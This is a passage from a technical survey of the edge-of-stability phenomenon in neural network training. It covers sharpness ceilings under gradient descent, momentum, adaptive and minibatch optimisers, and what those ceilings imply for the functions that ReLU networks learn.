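where σ is the largest singular value of the target. If σ is 1, the flattest minimum has a sharpness of 2 for two layers and 10 for ten layers, so the largest learning rate with a feasible minimum drops from 1 to 0.2.

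For learning rates up to √2 times this limit and small, unbalanced initial weights, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the imbalance in the leading singular value shrinks to zero in the limit. The weights then oscillate around the flattest minimum. The oscillation involves only the leading singular directions of the target, and the learning rate determines how many.

### Does the ceiling select the flattest minimum?

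Every zero-loss minimum with sharpness at or below the ceiling solves the constrained problem equally well, so these results do not imply that gradient descent moves toward the flattest one. Once the weights reach any such minimum, no force remains to lower the sharpness.

With η = 0.5, gradient descent on ½(xy − 1)² from (1.8, 0.5) converges to a minimum with a sharpness of 3.58. This is below the ceiling of 4, so the run need not move to the flatter minimum at (1, 1), which has a sharpness of 2. Ghosh and colleagues show the same behaviour for a target of 5. Just below the learning rate at which the flattest minimum becomes unstable, the weights oscillate for a while and become more balanced, then settle at an unbalanced minimum. The imbalance goes to zero only above that rate.

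In Chen and Bruna's matrix experiments, the pressure acted only in the unstable direction. They factorised a matrix as a product of two others, using a learning rate that made every minimum unstable in the leading direction alone. The leading singular values of the two factors became equal, but the others could remain unequal because the curvature in their directions was already low enough for stability.

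Other algorithms do keep lowering the sharpness. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, study normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that every step has length η. At a distance |x| from the valley floor, the gradient has length about S|x|, so the effective learning rate is η/(S|x|). As |x| approaches zero, this rate grows without limit and the sharpness ceiling falls to zero, so no minimum with positive sharpness can be stable.

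The third-order part of gradient descent's step was −½ηx²∇S. With the effective learning rate in place of η, it becomes −½η|x|∇S/S. Successive iterates lie on opposite sides of the valley, a distance η apart, so |x| averages η/2. The average movement per step is then

−¼η²∇ln S

with only the component along the manifold of minima retained. Arora and colleagues prove that the weights follow this flow as η tends to zero, over a number of steps of order 1/η². They obtain a similar flow for ordinary gradient descent on √L. The proofs assume a unique top eigenvalue and add occasional noise of order η¹⁰⁰, which their experiments did not need.

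In their example, the loss (1 + x²)y², the minima are the points with y = 0, where the sharpness is 2(1 + x²). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, ordinary gradient descent can stop at any minimum with |x| ≤ 3, but normalised gradient descent keeps moving towards the flattest minimum, at x = 0.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method designed to find flat regions, also does not need a ceiling. Before each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction of the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and applies it at the original weights. If the first gradient points along the top eigenvector, the new one contains the term ½ρ²∇S. An oscillation exerts the same force, but in SAM its strength depends on ρ, which the user chooses. At the edge of stability, the oscillation's force adjusts to hold the sharpness at 2/η, and it vanishes below that level. SAM's force continues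 below it, so SAM acts more like a penalty on sharpness than a limit.

Weight decay can also favour flat minima. Adding the penalty ½λ(x² + y²) to ½(xy − 1)², with λ below ½, leaves only the minima at x = y = ±√(1 − λ). Their sharpness is 2 − 2λ at every learning rate for which they are stable. Here the penalty, rather than the ceiling, removes the sharper minima.

### Squared error and cross-entropy

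With squared error, training that reaches the ceiling usually ends near it. Zhu and colleagues trained a five-layer network with smooth activations on 50 images from two CIFAR-10 classes at η = 0.01. The loss converged to zero and the sharpness to 199.97, just below the ceiling of 200. Near the end, the weights followed a parabola like the one in the four-layer scalar model. The trajectory lay mostly in a plane, which supports the comparison, but such a small task is a favourable case. A two-layer linear network in the same paper ended far below its ceilings, as the scalar model of depth two does.

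Liang and Montúfar trained a three-layer ReLU network with squared error for 5,000 steps at many learning rates η, then measured its final sharpness. At moderate rates, the sharpness was close to 2/η. At large rates, it varied erratically with η, taking nearly every value below 2/η. The upper limit held in both regimes, but the prediction that training ends at the ceiling requires a learning rate well below the point where training fails.

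Under cross-entropy, the sharpness often falls late in training, because the loss curves less as the margins grow. For a single example with margin m, the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) keeps falling as m grows, so if the network can classify every example correctly, the loss usually has no minimum at finite weights. In a two-layer scalar network with equal weights x and y and margin m = xy, the sharpness falls from 0.30 at m = 2 to 0.06 at m = 5 and 0.0009 at m = 10.

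Training therefore leaves the ceiling and continues outwards inside the stable region, with μ equal to zero, and never reaches an end point. *Product-Stability* cites proofs that the edge of stability is also temporary for logistic regression on separable data. The quantity that Kreisler and colleagues track does not help here, because gradient flow from any such point leads to a sharpness of zero. They leave the extension to cross-entropy open.

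The difference disappears if the labels are soft. With a target probability of q = 0.9 instead of 1, the loss has its minimum at a finite margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, where its curvature is 0.09. *Product-Stability* proves that P is positive for every soft target q, and its formula gives a final sharpness of about 2/η − 0.017η. The theorem covers only two weights and one output, but it suggests that the late drop comes from the lack of a finite minimum rather than from cross-entropy itself.

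### What lowering the learning rate does

Most training runs lower the learning rate before they end, which raises the sharpness ceiling. The effect of this change depends on where the weights are at the time.

Lowering the learning rate raises the sharpness ceiling but does not move the weights from an interior or edge minimum, because the gradient there is already zero. For example, a network that has fitted its data exactly at η = 0.01 with a sharpness of 200 will stay at 200 if the learning rate is halved.

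When the learning rate is lowered at a pinned point, the loss falls in two stages. First the oscillation dies out, which removes its contribution of about 2μ/η to the training loss. Then the average position moves in the direction the old ceiling had blocked, and the sharpness rises until it reaches the new ceiling or the gradient vanishes. The first stage can be fast and look like a sudden improvement, although the average position has barely moved.

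If no minimum was feasible before the learning rate was cut, training ends at a very flat point. For example, training on ½(xy − 1)² at η = 1.05 settles into an orbit. Cutting η to 0.5 then leads to (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2. The new ceiling of 4 allows sharper minima, but training doesn't reach them because x and y are already equal and gradient descent keeps them equal. Chen and Bruna observe the same effect in a network with a single ReLU neuron.

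The final sharpness also depends on when the learning rate is cut. Kreisler and colleagues point out that after a cut to a very small learning rate, training nearly follows gradient flow, so it ends at about the sharpness that gradient flow would have reached from the weights at that moment. In the run from (2, 0), the final sharpness is 4.47 if the cut comes before the first step, 3.61 if it comes after one step, and 2.62 after three. Training longer at a high learning rate therefore leads to a flatter end point, even though the sharpness often rises after the cut. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate in mid-training, the sharpness rose because the loss had not yet reached a minimum.

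With a gradual schedule, training may leave the ceiling well before the end. With one eigenvalue at the ceiling, the central flow's oscillation vanishes when η falls by more than ½αη³ per step, as derived earlier. Suppose that η falls linearly from η₀ to zero over T steps and that α stays constant. When a fraction f of the steps remains, the ceiling pulls away if

f³ < 2/(αη₀²T)

For η₀ = 0.01, T = 10,000 and α = 16, the sharpness falls behind the ceiling halfway through the schedule. In the second half, oscillation no longer holds the sharpness down, and training continues inside the stable region. If α is 2 or less, the sharpness falls behind as soon as the decay begins.

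## Do minibatch, momentum and adaptive methods have a ceiling too?

Most optimisers used in practice compute gradients on random batches and carry over part of the previous step, and many also give each weight its own step size. These changes to plain gradient descent move the ceiling, and some also change the kind of curvature it applies to. In the table, β is the momentum coefficient, a number between 0 and 1, whereas earlier sections used β for ‖∇S‖².

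| Method | What has a ceiling | Level | Constrained problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy ball, full batch | sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | yes |
| Nesterov momentum, full batch | sharpness | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) | yes |
| RMSProp, full batch | sharpness after the optimiser's rescaling | 2/η | yes, but the optimiser moves the constraint |
| Adam, full batch | sharpness after the optimiser's rescaling | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)) | yes, but the optimiser moves the constraint |
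| Steps measured in another norm | generalised sharpness | 2/η | easy to state, path unknown |
| Minibatch gradient descent | batch sharpness | about 2/η | none agreed |
| Minibatch heavy ball | batch sharpness | from 2(1 − β)/η to 2(1 + β)/η | none agreed |

### Momentum

Heavy-ball momentum keeps a velocity v, which adds each new gradient to a fraction β of the old velocity:

v(t+1) = βv(t) + ∇L(w(t)) and w(t+1) = w(t) − ηv(t+1)

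On the quadratic ½Sx², eliminating v gives

x(t+1) = (1 + β − ηS) x(t) − βx(t−1)

The solutions are combinations of powers rᵗ, where r satisfies

r² − (1 + β − ηS) r + β = 0

The two roots multiply to β. If they are complex, each has size √β, which is below 1, so the oscillation dies out. Heavy ball can therefore become unstable only when a real root passes 1 or −1. Substituting r = 1 gives S = 0, and r = −1 gives ηS = 2 + 2β. Heavy ball is stable on the quadratic exactly when S lies between 0 and (2 + 2β)/η.

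With β = 0.9 this ceiling is 3.8/η, almost twice that of gradient descent. When the gradient g changes sign at every step, the velocity settles at g(1 − β + β² − …) = g/(1 + β), so momentum shortens the jumps across the valley. When the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the velocity builds up to g/(1 − β), ten times g, so movement along the valley floor speeds up. Nesterov momentum evaluates the gradient at the point where the velocity is about to take the weights. Its ceiling at β = 0.9 is about 1.36/η, lower than that of gradient descent.

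In the 2021 experiments of Cohen and colleagues, sharpness reached these levels and stayed near them during full-batch training with momentum. Lee and Lee tested a more general formula on their ten optimisers, each of which takes a fixed weighted sum of past gradients as its step. If Q is the factor by which the optimiser multiplies a steady gradient, the ceiling is 2/(ηQΓ), where Γ is the strength of the optimiser's response to the oscillation at which it first becomes unstable, divided by Q. For heavy ball, Q = 1/(1 − β) and Γ = (1 − β)/(1 + β), which gives the result above. The formula accurately predicted the final sharpness at high learning rates. The optimisers that keep two velocities can first become unstable at an oscillation whose period is not two steps.

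### Central flows with momentum

In 2026, Regis and Chewi derived a central flow for heavy ball. They write the velocity as a running average, m(t+1) = βm(t) + (1 − β)∇L(w(t)). This is the same method with η(1 − β) in place of η, so the ceiling becomes 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)), or 38/η at β = 0.9. On a period-two orbit, the swing in m is always −2/η times the swing in w, so they can eliminate it and keep only the covariance Σ of the weights. With F = ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩ for the force that the oscillation exerts, the flow is

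dw̄/dt = −η[βm̄ + (1 − β)(∇L + F)]

dm̄/dt = (1 − β)(∇L + F − m̄)

The matrix Σ again comes from a complementarity problem, now with the heavy-ball ceiling. The flow is at rest only if m̄ = 0 and ∇L + F = 0, which is the KKT condition of the earlier constrained problem with this new ceiling. The path to such a point is different because the projection acts on the heavy-ball step instead of the negative gradient. That step includes older gradients, and the equations do not rule out a temporary rise in the loss.

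In the valley example, η = 0.1 and β = 0.9 give a ceiling of 38 in the first convention, so the unconstrained minimum, with sharpness 21, is stable. Raising η to 0.19 lowers the ceiling to 20, the same as for gradient descent at η = 0.1. Heavy ball can then alternate exactly between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), as gradient descent did. The swings are the same size because the multiplier at the constrained minimum depends only on the loss and the ceiling.

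Momentum makes the oscillation less regular. At β = 0.9, in the averaged convention, the ceiling on ηS is 38, and the roots are complex for ηS between 0.026 and 37.97. So when an eigenvalue falls slightly below the ceiling, the weights and velocity rotate around each other instead of simply alternating. Regis and Chewi measured the ratio of the two swings and found that it fluctuated around 2/η. The relation held much better after averaging over time, and the central flow requires only this averaged relation.

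### Adaptive methods rescale the curvature

RMSProp keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by √ν. Let the preconditioner P be the diagonal matrix with entries √ν. The step is then −ηP⁻¹∇L, ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero. Adam replaces ∇L in this step with a running average of the gradient.

If P were fixed, RMSProp would be gradient descent in other coordinates. Let z = P^½w. The gradient with respect to z is P^−½∇L, and the update becomes a plain gradient step in z. The Hessian in these coordinates is

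P^−½ H P^−½

so its largest eigenvalue, the preconditioned sharpness, is the quantity with a ceiling at 2/η. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues used this measure in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) to show that the oscillations of adaptive optimisers are a version of the same phenomenon. For Adam, the ceiling is the one for heavy ball in the averaged convention.

Regis and Chewi tested their central flow for Adam on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with the common settings of 0.9 for the gradient average and 0.999 for the squared gradients. The preconditioned sharpness stayed within a few percent of 38/η. At η = 10⁻⁵ that is 3.8 million, which is hard to interpret without knowing the preconditioner P. The central flow and the rod flow both stayed closer to Adam's average position than a flow without oscillations did, by a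 factor of twenty to thirty on the fully connected network and the vision transformer but only about six on the convolutional network. On the fully connected and convolutional networks, the improvement was far smaller than with gradient descent.

### RMSProp moves its own constraint

For RMSProp, the stable region is the set where (2/η)P − H has no negative eigenvalue. As P changes during training, so does this set. In the central flow, ν follows

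dν/dt = (1 − β₂)[(∇L)² + diag(HΣH) − ν]

where the square is entry by entry and β₂ sets the length of the running average. A larger oscillation raises ν and therefore P, which lowers the preconditioned sharpness even if the weights do not move to a flatter place. Gradient descent has no such second way back to stability.

Cohen and colleagues, who introduced this flow in their central-flows paper, describe the value at which P settles, with the weights held still, as the solution of a convex program. It follows from the equation above. Because Σ lies where H and (2/η)P agree, HΣH equals (4/η²)PΣP. With g for the gradient at the average position, setting dν/dt to zero gives, for every weight i,

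g_i²/P_i² + (4/η²)Σ_ii = 1

Together with the usual conditions on Σ, these are the KKT conditions for

minimise Σ_i (P_i + g_i²/P_i) subject to (2/η)P − H having no negative eigenvalue

where Σ_i denotes a sum over the weights.

When oscillations dominate the gradient, the terms with g_i are negligible. With c_i = 2P_i/η, the problem reduces to minimising the sum of the c_i while diag(c) − H has no negative eigenvalue. The effective learning rate of weight i is η/P_i = 2/c_i, so RMSProp settles on the stable set of learning rates with the largest harmonic mean. For example, if the Hessian has diagonal entries of 100 and 1 and off-diagonal entries of 5, the solution is c = (105, 6), which gives effective learning rates of about 0.019 and 0.33. Plain gradient descent could use a learning rate of at most about 0.020 for both weights.

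These effective rates no longer depend on the learning rate η. Instead, η sets the size of the oscillation, because the settled condition gives Σ_ii = η²/4 for every weight. By duality, the force from this oscillation is the gradient of the penalty (η²/8) Σ_i c_i, where c solves the simpler program at the current weights. So if P adjusts much faster than the weights, the hard ceiling on curvature becomes a penalty that grows with η².

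The difference is large in the valley example. Gradient descent at η = 0.1 hovers around y = 0, where the sharpness is 20. For RMSProp at the same η, the penalty pulls y down with a strength of only 0.00125, and the average position settles at about y = 0.998, almost at the unconstrained minimum. The preconditioned sharpness is still at its ceiling, so a plateau in preconditioned sharpness doesn't imply that training is keeping the ordinary sharpness low. Cohen and colleagues find that RMSProp both adapts its step sizes to the curvature and is steered to regions where larger steps are stable.

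### Steps in other norms

Gradient descent chooses the step d that minimises ∇L·d + ‖d‖²/(2η), with ‖d‖ the ordinary length. Other norms give other methods. If ‖d‖ is the largest entry of d in absolute value, every weight moves by the same amount and only the signs of the gradient determine the direction. The natural replacement for sharpness is

the maximum of dᵀHd over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ 1

The descent lemma still holds when this generalised sharpness replaces the largest eigenvalue, and its guarantee that the loss will fall still applies only below 2/η. A Hessian with 20 and 1 on its diagonal and 3 off it has a largest eigenvalue of about 20.5, but its generalised sharpness for the largest-entry norm is 27.

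Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues extended the edge of stability to non-Euclidean gradient descent in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026). Bounding the generalised sharpness gives the matching constrained problem, but the bound does not determine which path training takes within it. Regis and Chewi leave central flows for optimisers outside the Adam family to future work.

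### Random batches

With small random batches, the full-batch sharpness usually stops rising well below 2/η. To see why, suppose a model has one weight, x. Half the batches have the loss 10x², with curvature 20, and the other half have a loss that doesn't depend on x, so the full-batch sharpness is 10. At η = 0.1, where the ceiling is 20, full-batch gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. With random batches, x changes sign on each curved batch and stays the same on each flat one, so its size never shrinks. With any larger η it grows, so training is already at its stability limit at η = 0.1, although the sharpness is only half of 2/η.

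Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, therefore measure the curvature that each step actually meets. Let g_B and H_B be the gradient and Hessian on batch B, and let E be the average over batches. The batch sharpness is

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

On a quadratic, a step on batch B changes the loss on that batch by −η‖g_B‖² + ½η²g_BᵀH_Bg_B. The average of this change over batches is zero exactly when the batch sharpness is 2/η. In the example with the flat batches, the batch sharpness is 20, as expected.

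In experiments with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet, all trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value at every batch size. Full-batch sharpness settled lower for smaller batches. Random batches keep the weights oscillating at any fixed learning rate, so oscillation alone would not have shown that training was at the edge of stability. More direct evidence came from changing the settings mid-run. Raising η or shrinking the batch after the plateau made the loss spike and the curvature drop, while lowering η or enlarging the batch let the sharpness rise again. Shrinking the batch is the stronger test because it leaves the full-batch Hessian unchanged at that moment. The full-batch sharpness therefore cannot have triggered the spike.

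The case for a ceiling on batch sharpness rests mainly on the experiments, because the theorem behind it seems to need a further condition. Andreyev and Beneventano state that once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin, of order η, the batch gradients grow exponentially on the quadratic approximation. But suppose the curvature for a single weight x is 5 on half the batches and 15 on the other half. The batch sharpness is then (5³ + 15³)/(5² + 15²) = 14, which is above 2/η ≈ 13.3 when η = 0.15. The two kinds of batch multiply x by 0.25 and −1.25, so the mean of x² falls by about 19% per step and training converges. Scaling the curvatures up and η down by the same factor leaves these multipliers unchanged but shrinks the theorem's margin, so the margin doesn't rule out such cases.

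### Momentum with small batches

Heavy-ball momentum raises the sharpness ceiling in full-batch training but lowers it when batches are small. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that batch sharpness levels off near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. At β = 0.9, these levels are 0.2/η and 3.8/η, a factor of 19 apart. In training on 8,000 images, small batches were those with at most 16 images. Between the small-batch and large-batch ranges, the plateau rises gradually with batch size, and much of the usual training on CIFAR-10 falls in this intermediate range.

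Their calculation for one weight covers both ends. If the curvature has mean a and variance s² across batches, the mean of x² stays bounded up to

a/(1 + β) + s²/(a(1 − β)) = 2/η

Without variation between batches, this is the heavy-ball ceiling. When s² dominates, the factor 1 − β lowers the ceiling. Momentum cancels gradients that alternate regularly, but not fluctuations that are independent from step to step, and each of those keeps pushing the weights for many steps. In the example with the flat batches, s equals a, so the largest stable mean curvature is 1/η without momentum and only about 0.19/η with β = 0.9.

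In one test with batches of 16, Andreyev and colleagues raised β from 0.9 to 0.95 partway through training. The loss spiked and batch sharpness settled at a lower level, whereas in full-batch training the same change would have allowed higher sharpness. In another test, with batches of four, heavy ball at η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 reached about the same full-batch sharpness as plain minibatch descent at η = 0.01. The two runs still followed different paths, so methods with the same sharpness ceiling can reach different solutions. The experiments only cover networks up to the size of a ResNet-18, and no theorem links batch sharpness directly to instability under momentum.

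### Noise as a soft barrier

There is another way to read the lower plateau, which keeps the full-batch constraint and adds noise to it. At the ceiling, the constrained problem needs an oscillation with mean square σ² = 2μ to hold the sharpness down. Below the ceiling this oscillation decays in full-batch training, but gradient noise keeps it alive. If the noise along the top eigenvector has variance τ², a steady oscillation satisfies

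σ² = (1 − ηS)²σ² + η²τ²

Setting σ² = 2μ and solving near the ceiling gives

2/η − S ≈ ητ²/(4μ)

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives this gap. The sharpness stays below 2/η by an amount proportional to the noise, because the noise already produces the oscillation that the constraint requires. In the valley example with η = 0.1 and τ² = 4, the average position settles at about y = −0.17 instead of 0.

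With label noise the same force comes from an explicit penalty. Suppose that we add fresh random errors to the training labels at every step, and that the network otherwise fits its data. For squared error, the gradient noise then has covariance κH, where κ grows with the size of the errors and shrinks with the batch. Putting τ² = κS into the steady-state equation gives σ² = κη/(2 − ηS), and the force ½σ²∇S is the gradient of

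−½κ ln(1 − ηS/2)

Summed over all eigenvalues, this is the regulariser that Damian, Ma and Lee found in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021). It is finite below the ceiling and infinite at it. Its force is twice as strong at half the ceiling as in flat regions, and a hundred times as strong at 99% of the ceiling. Numerical optimisers also use a logarithmic barrier like this to solve constrained problems, and they recover the hard constraint by shrinking the barrier's coefficient to zero. Here κ is that coefficient, so full-batch training looks like the limit κ → 0, where the barrier becomes a hard constraint.

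The derivation does not cover most of training. Cohen and colleagues note that existing descriptions of the average path of minibatch descent hold only in limiting regimes, such as very small η, and only when the loss is already near zero.

Evidence for the noise account is mixed. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* reports that a fully connected network trained at η = 0.01 settled at a sharpness of 190.8 with batches of 50 and 207.8 with the full batch. For a convolutional network, the values were about 131 and 202. The gap should be inversely proportional to the batch size, which means an exponent of −1, but the fitted exponent was −1.27. The paper's test of this scaling is more convincing than its test of the gap's size, because the predicted size is sensitive to how α is measured.

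Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law across their networks and learning rates. They then replaced batches of 16 with full-batch gradients plus Gaussian noise. This did not keep the sharpness well below 2/η when the noise was the same in every direction or copied only the diagonal of the minibatch covariance. Randomly reweighting the examples did keep it well below 2/η, and this also makes the Hessian vary from step to step. The gap formula uses only additive noise, so it probably leaves out the larger effect at small batch sizes. It may still be adequate for larger batches, where the Hessian varies less.

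### Why minibatch training has no agreed constrained problem

Replacing S(w) ≤ 2/η with the same bound on batch sharpness gives a constraint that is undefined at points where training might end. When the network fits every example exactly, all the batch gradients vanish and batch sharpness becomes zero divided by zero. With several weights, even its limit can depend on the direction from which training approaches. Papers also define batch sharpness differently, as the 2024 paper divides one average by another and the 2026 paper on momentum averages the ratio over batches.

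A constrained problem also needs a force that enforces the constraint. For full-batch descent, this is the −½ηx²∇S term in each step. Nobody has derived the corresponding force for batch sharpness, or shown that minibatch training follows the path such a force would produce. Andreyev and Beneventano conjecture that the mechanism resembles self-stabilisation. Cohen and colleagues name a central flow for minibatch training as an open problem, as do Regis and Chewi.

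A lower ceiling on the full-batch sharpness, chosen to suit the batch size, does not work either. When Andreyev and Beneventano cut the learning rate mid-run, the sharpness rose again but levelled off below the value it reached in a run that used the smaller rate from the start. Both runs had the same learning rate and batch size by then, so a ceiling set by those two numbers alone cannot explain both plateaus.

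## What does the ceiling say about the function a network learns?

The ceiling constrains a network's weights, but users care about the function those weights compute, especially its outputs on inputs outside the training set. Researchers call good performance on those inputs generalisation, and often measure it by the generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data. For a sharpness ceiling to help, it must exclude some of the functions that fit the training data, and the excluded functions must be ones that generalise poorly. For small networks trained with squared error, theorists have proved that the ceiling does exclude some of these functions. Whether the excluded functions generalise poorly depends heavily on the data.

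### From sharpness to the network's gradients

Most of the papers in this section use half the mean squared error as their loss:

L = (1/2n) Σ (f(x_j) − y_j)²

Here x_j is now the j-th of n training inputs, y_j its label and f the function the network computes. At a minimum that fits every example exactly, the errors are zero, so only the Gauss–Newton term of the Hessian, introduced earlier, remains. With ∇f(x_j) for the gradient of the j-th output with respect to the weights, and v for any direction of length one, this term gives

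vᵀHv = (1/n) Σ (∇f(x_j)·v)²

The right side is the mean squared rate at which the outputs change as the weights move along v. The sharpness S is the largest value of this quantity over all v, so S ≤ 2/η limits how sensitive the outputs can be to the weights. With η = 0.01, moving the weights in any direction changes the outputs at a root-mean-square rate of at most √200, or about 14.

This is a limit on an average over examples. A single output can be far more sensitive, because the inequality only gives ‖∇f(x_j)‖² ≤ 2n/η, which grows with the number of examples. The average gradient J̄ = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x_j) obeys a stricter limit. Taking v along J̄, and using the fact that a mean square is at least the square of the mean, gives

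‖J̄‖² ≤ S ≤ 2/η

### One input: a limit on bending

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) relates the weights to the function for networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The output is a sum of terms c·max(0, ax + b), one for each neuron, plus a constant called the output bias. The function is therefore made of straight pieces, and its slope changes by |ac| at each neuron's knot, the point t = −b/a.

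Suppose a is positive, so that the neuron is active on inputs above t. Let p be the fraction of training inputs there, m their average distance from t, and μ their average position. The average derivatives of the output with respect to c, a and b are apm, cpμ and cp. A sum of two squares is at least twice the product of the numbers squared, so this neuron's contribution to ‖J̄‖² satisfies

p²(a²m² + c²(1 + μ²)) ≥ 2|ac| · p²m√(1 + μ²)

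If a is negative, the same holds with the inputs below t. Let g(t) be the smaller of the two values of p²m√(1 + μ²), computed from the inputs above t and from those below it. The output bias adds 1 to ‖J̄‖², because its derivative is 1 on every example. Summing over the neurons gives

S ≥ 1 + 2∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx

where the integral adds up the changes of slope, each weighted by g at its knot. Combining this with S ≤ 2/η gives the theorem of Mulayoff and colleagues:

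∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

The first theorem holds for any number of neurons and any initial weights, as long as no knot falls exactly on a training input. A second theorem allows such knots but adds a term, which is small when the network has only a few more neurons than the function needs.

A simple example has three training inputs, −1, 0 and 1, with labels 0, h and 0. Between −1 and 1 the weight g(x) is about 0.157(1 − |x|), so every function through the three points has a weighted bending of at least 0.314h, wherever its knots are. For h = 1, no exact fit satisfies the bound once η exceeds about 1.23, so gradient descent cannot settle on one. With η = 0.1, the bound excludes exact fits only when h is above about 30.

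The weight g is largest near the middle of the data, falls towards the outermost inputs and is zero beyond them. So the ceiling restricts bending most in the middle and not at all outside the range of the data. When Mulayoff and colleagues trained a network by full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point at several learning rates, larger rates gave smoother functions, especially in the middle. The function from a large rate was flat there but bent strongly beyond the data. In another run, they tripled the learning rate when training was close to a minimum. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum with a smoother function, which is good evidence that the learning rate itself caused the smoothing.

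Whether a ceiling on sharpness restricts the function a network learns, as well as its weights, depends on the architecture. In deep linear networks, as Mulayoff and colleagues point out, minima that compute different functions can be equally sharp. The ceiling then restricts how a function is split across the layers, but not which function the network computes.

### Noisy labels

Real labels contain errors, and a network that fits them exactly also fits the errors. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, extended the bound to networks that do not fit exactly. They showed that for this architecture the other term of the Hessian, which contains the errors, can change the sharpness by at most 2x_max√(2L), where x_max is the largest size of an input (or 1, if that is larger). This gives

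∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ S/2 − ½ + x_max√(2L)

The inequality holds wherever the loss is twice differentiable, even away from a minimum, so it also applies while training is still moving along the ceiling.

A function that fits noisy labels exactly must bend a lot. With n equally spaced inputs and random label errors of size σ, neighbouring inputs are a distance of order 1/n apart, so the slopes between them are of order σn. The slope changes by about this much at nearly every input, so the total change is of order σn². Qiao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every exact fit has at least this much weighted bending. Gradient descent can therefore settle on an exact fit only if η is at most of order 1/(σn²). Doubling the number of examples reduces this limit fourfold, however many neurons the network has.

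Limited bending also restricts the functions a network can learn, which guarantees how well it generalises to new data. Away from the ends of the data, the generalisation gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. If the network's training error is also no higher than that of the true function, its mean squared distance from the true function shrinks as n^(−4/5), which is essentially the best possible rate for functions with bounded total bending. Very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel limit cannot do better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a low training error, but it did in their experiments.

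Those experiments show the effect of the learning rate under full-batch training. The target was a tent-shaped function, sampled at 30 points with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and the network had 100 hidden neurons. As η decreased from 0.4 to 0.01, the learned function changed from a few straight pieces to a jagged line that followed the noise. The error against the true function first fell and then rose.

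The bound explains the small-η side of the U better than the large-η side. By a rough calculation, passing through all 30 noisy labels requires a weighted bending of about 14, which the bound allows only for η below about 0.07. The target tent requires only about 0.27, and the bound allows 2 even at the largest rate, η = 0.4. The bound alone therefore does not exclude the target here, although Qiao and colleagues expect very large learning rates to exclude functions close to the target.

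### More inputs

With several inputs, each neuron switches on across a flat boundary instead of at a point. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for exact fits, the sum of the slope changes, each weighted by a version of g for its boundary, is again at most 1/η − ½. Depth also affects which functions are available under the ceiling. The paper gives an example that networks with one hidden layer cannot stably approximate at any fixed positive learning rate, but that a network with two hidden layers can represent at a stable minimum.

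The bound keeps its form as the number of inputs d grows, but it excludes much less. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows this for inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1. The bound's weighting at a distance s inside the surface is proportional to s^(d+2), so a neuron whose boundary cuts off only a thin cap of the ball can have very large weights while adding almost nothing to the sharpness. In high dimensions, most of the data lie near the surface, and the number of separate caps grows exponentially with d.

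They prove that the worst generalisation gap in the stable region shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)) and no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), up to constants and logarithms. The last column below converts these rates into the factor by which the training set must grow to halve the gap:

| d | Inputs within 0.1 of the surface | s^(d+2) at s = 0.1 | Growth in data needed to halve the worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
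| 2 | 19% | 10⁻⁴ | 3 to 64 times |
| 5 | 41% | 10⁻⁷ | 8 to 4,096 times |
| 10 | 65% | 10⁻¹² | 45 to 4.2 million times |

For networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay, the known guarantee is n^(−1/4) in every dimension, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data. For d ≥ 8, even the lower figure for the stable region is greater than 16. A ceiling on sharpness is therefore a much weaker restriction than a limit on weight size.

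Gradient descent came close to this worst case in an experiment by Liang and colleagues. They trained a network of width 2,048 on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. At η = 0.9 the sharpness hovered around its ceiling of 2.2, and each neuron ended up with large weights and was active on at most 10% of the examples, which they call neural shattering. The mean squared error against the true function was about 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had essentially memorised the noise. With weight decay and η = 0.01 the error was 0.055. This second run changed both the weight decay and the learning rate, but the smaller learning rate raised the ceiling to 200, so a tighter ceiling cannot explain the improvement.

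### The shape of the data

Data sets with many inputs per example often vary in far fewer independent directions. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that the guarantee depends on the number of directions. If the inputs lie on a collection of m-dimensional balls, the gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever the number of inputs d.

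Data on the surface of a sphere are the opposite extreme. A flat boundary can separate any single point on a sphere from the rest, so a network can assign one neuron to each example. Each neuron is then active on only one of the n examples and adds very little to the Hessian. The paper constructs a network of at most n neurons that fits any labels of size up to D with a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 examples and D = 1, this bound is 1.003, which is below the ceiling for every η up to about 1.99, so the ceiling at those learning rates doesn't exclude any labelling of that size, even a random one.

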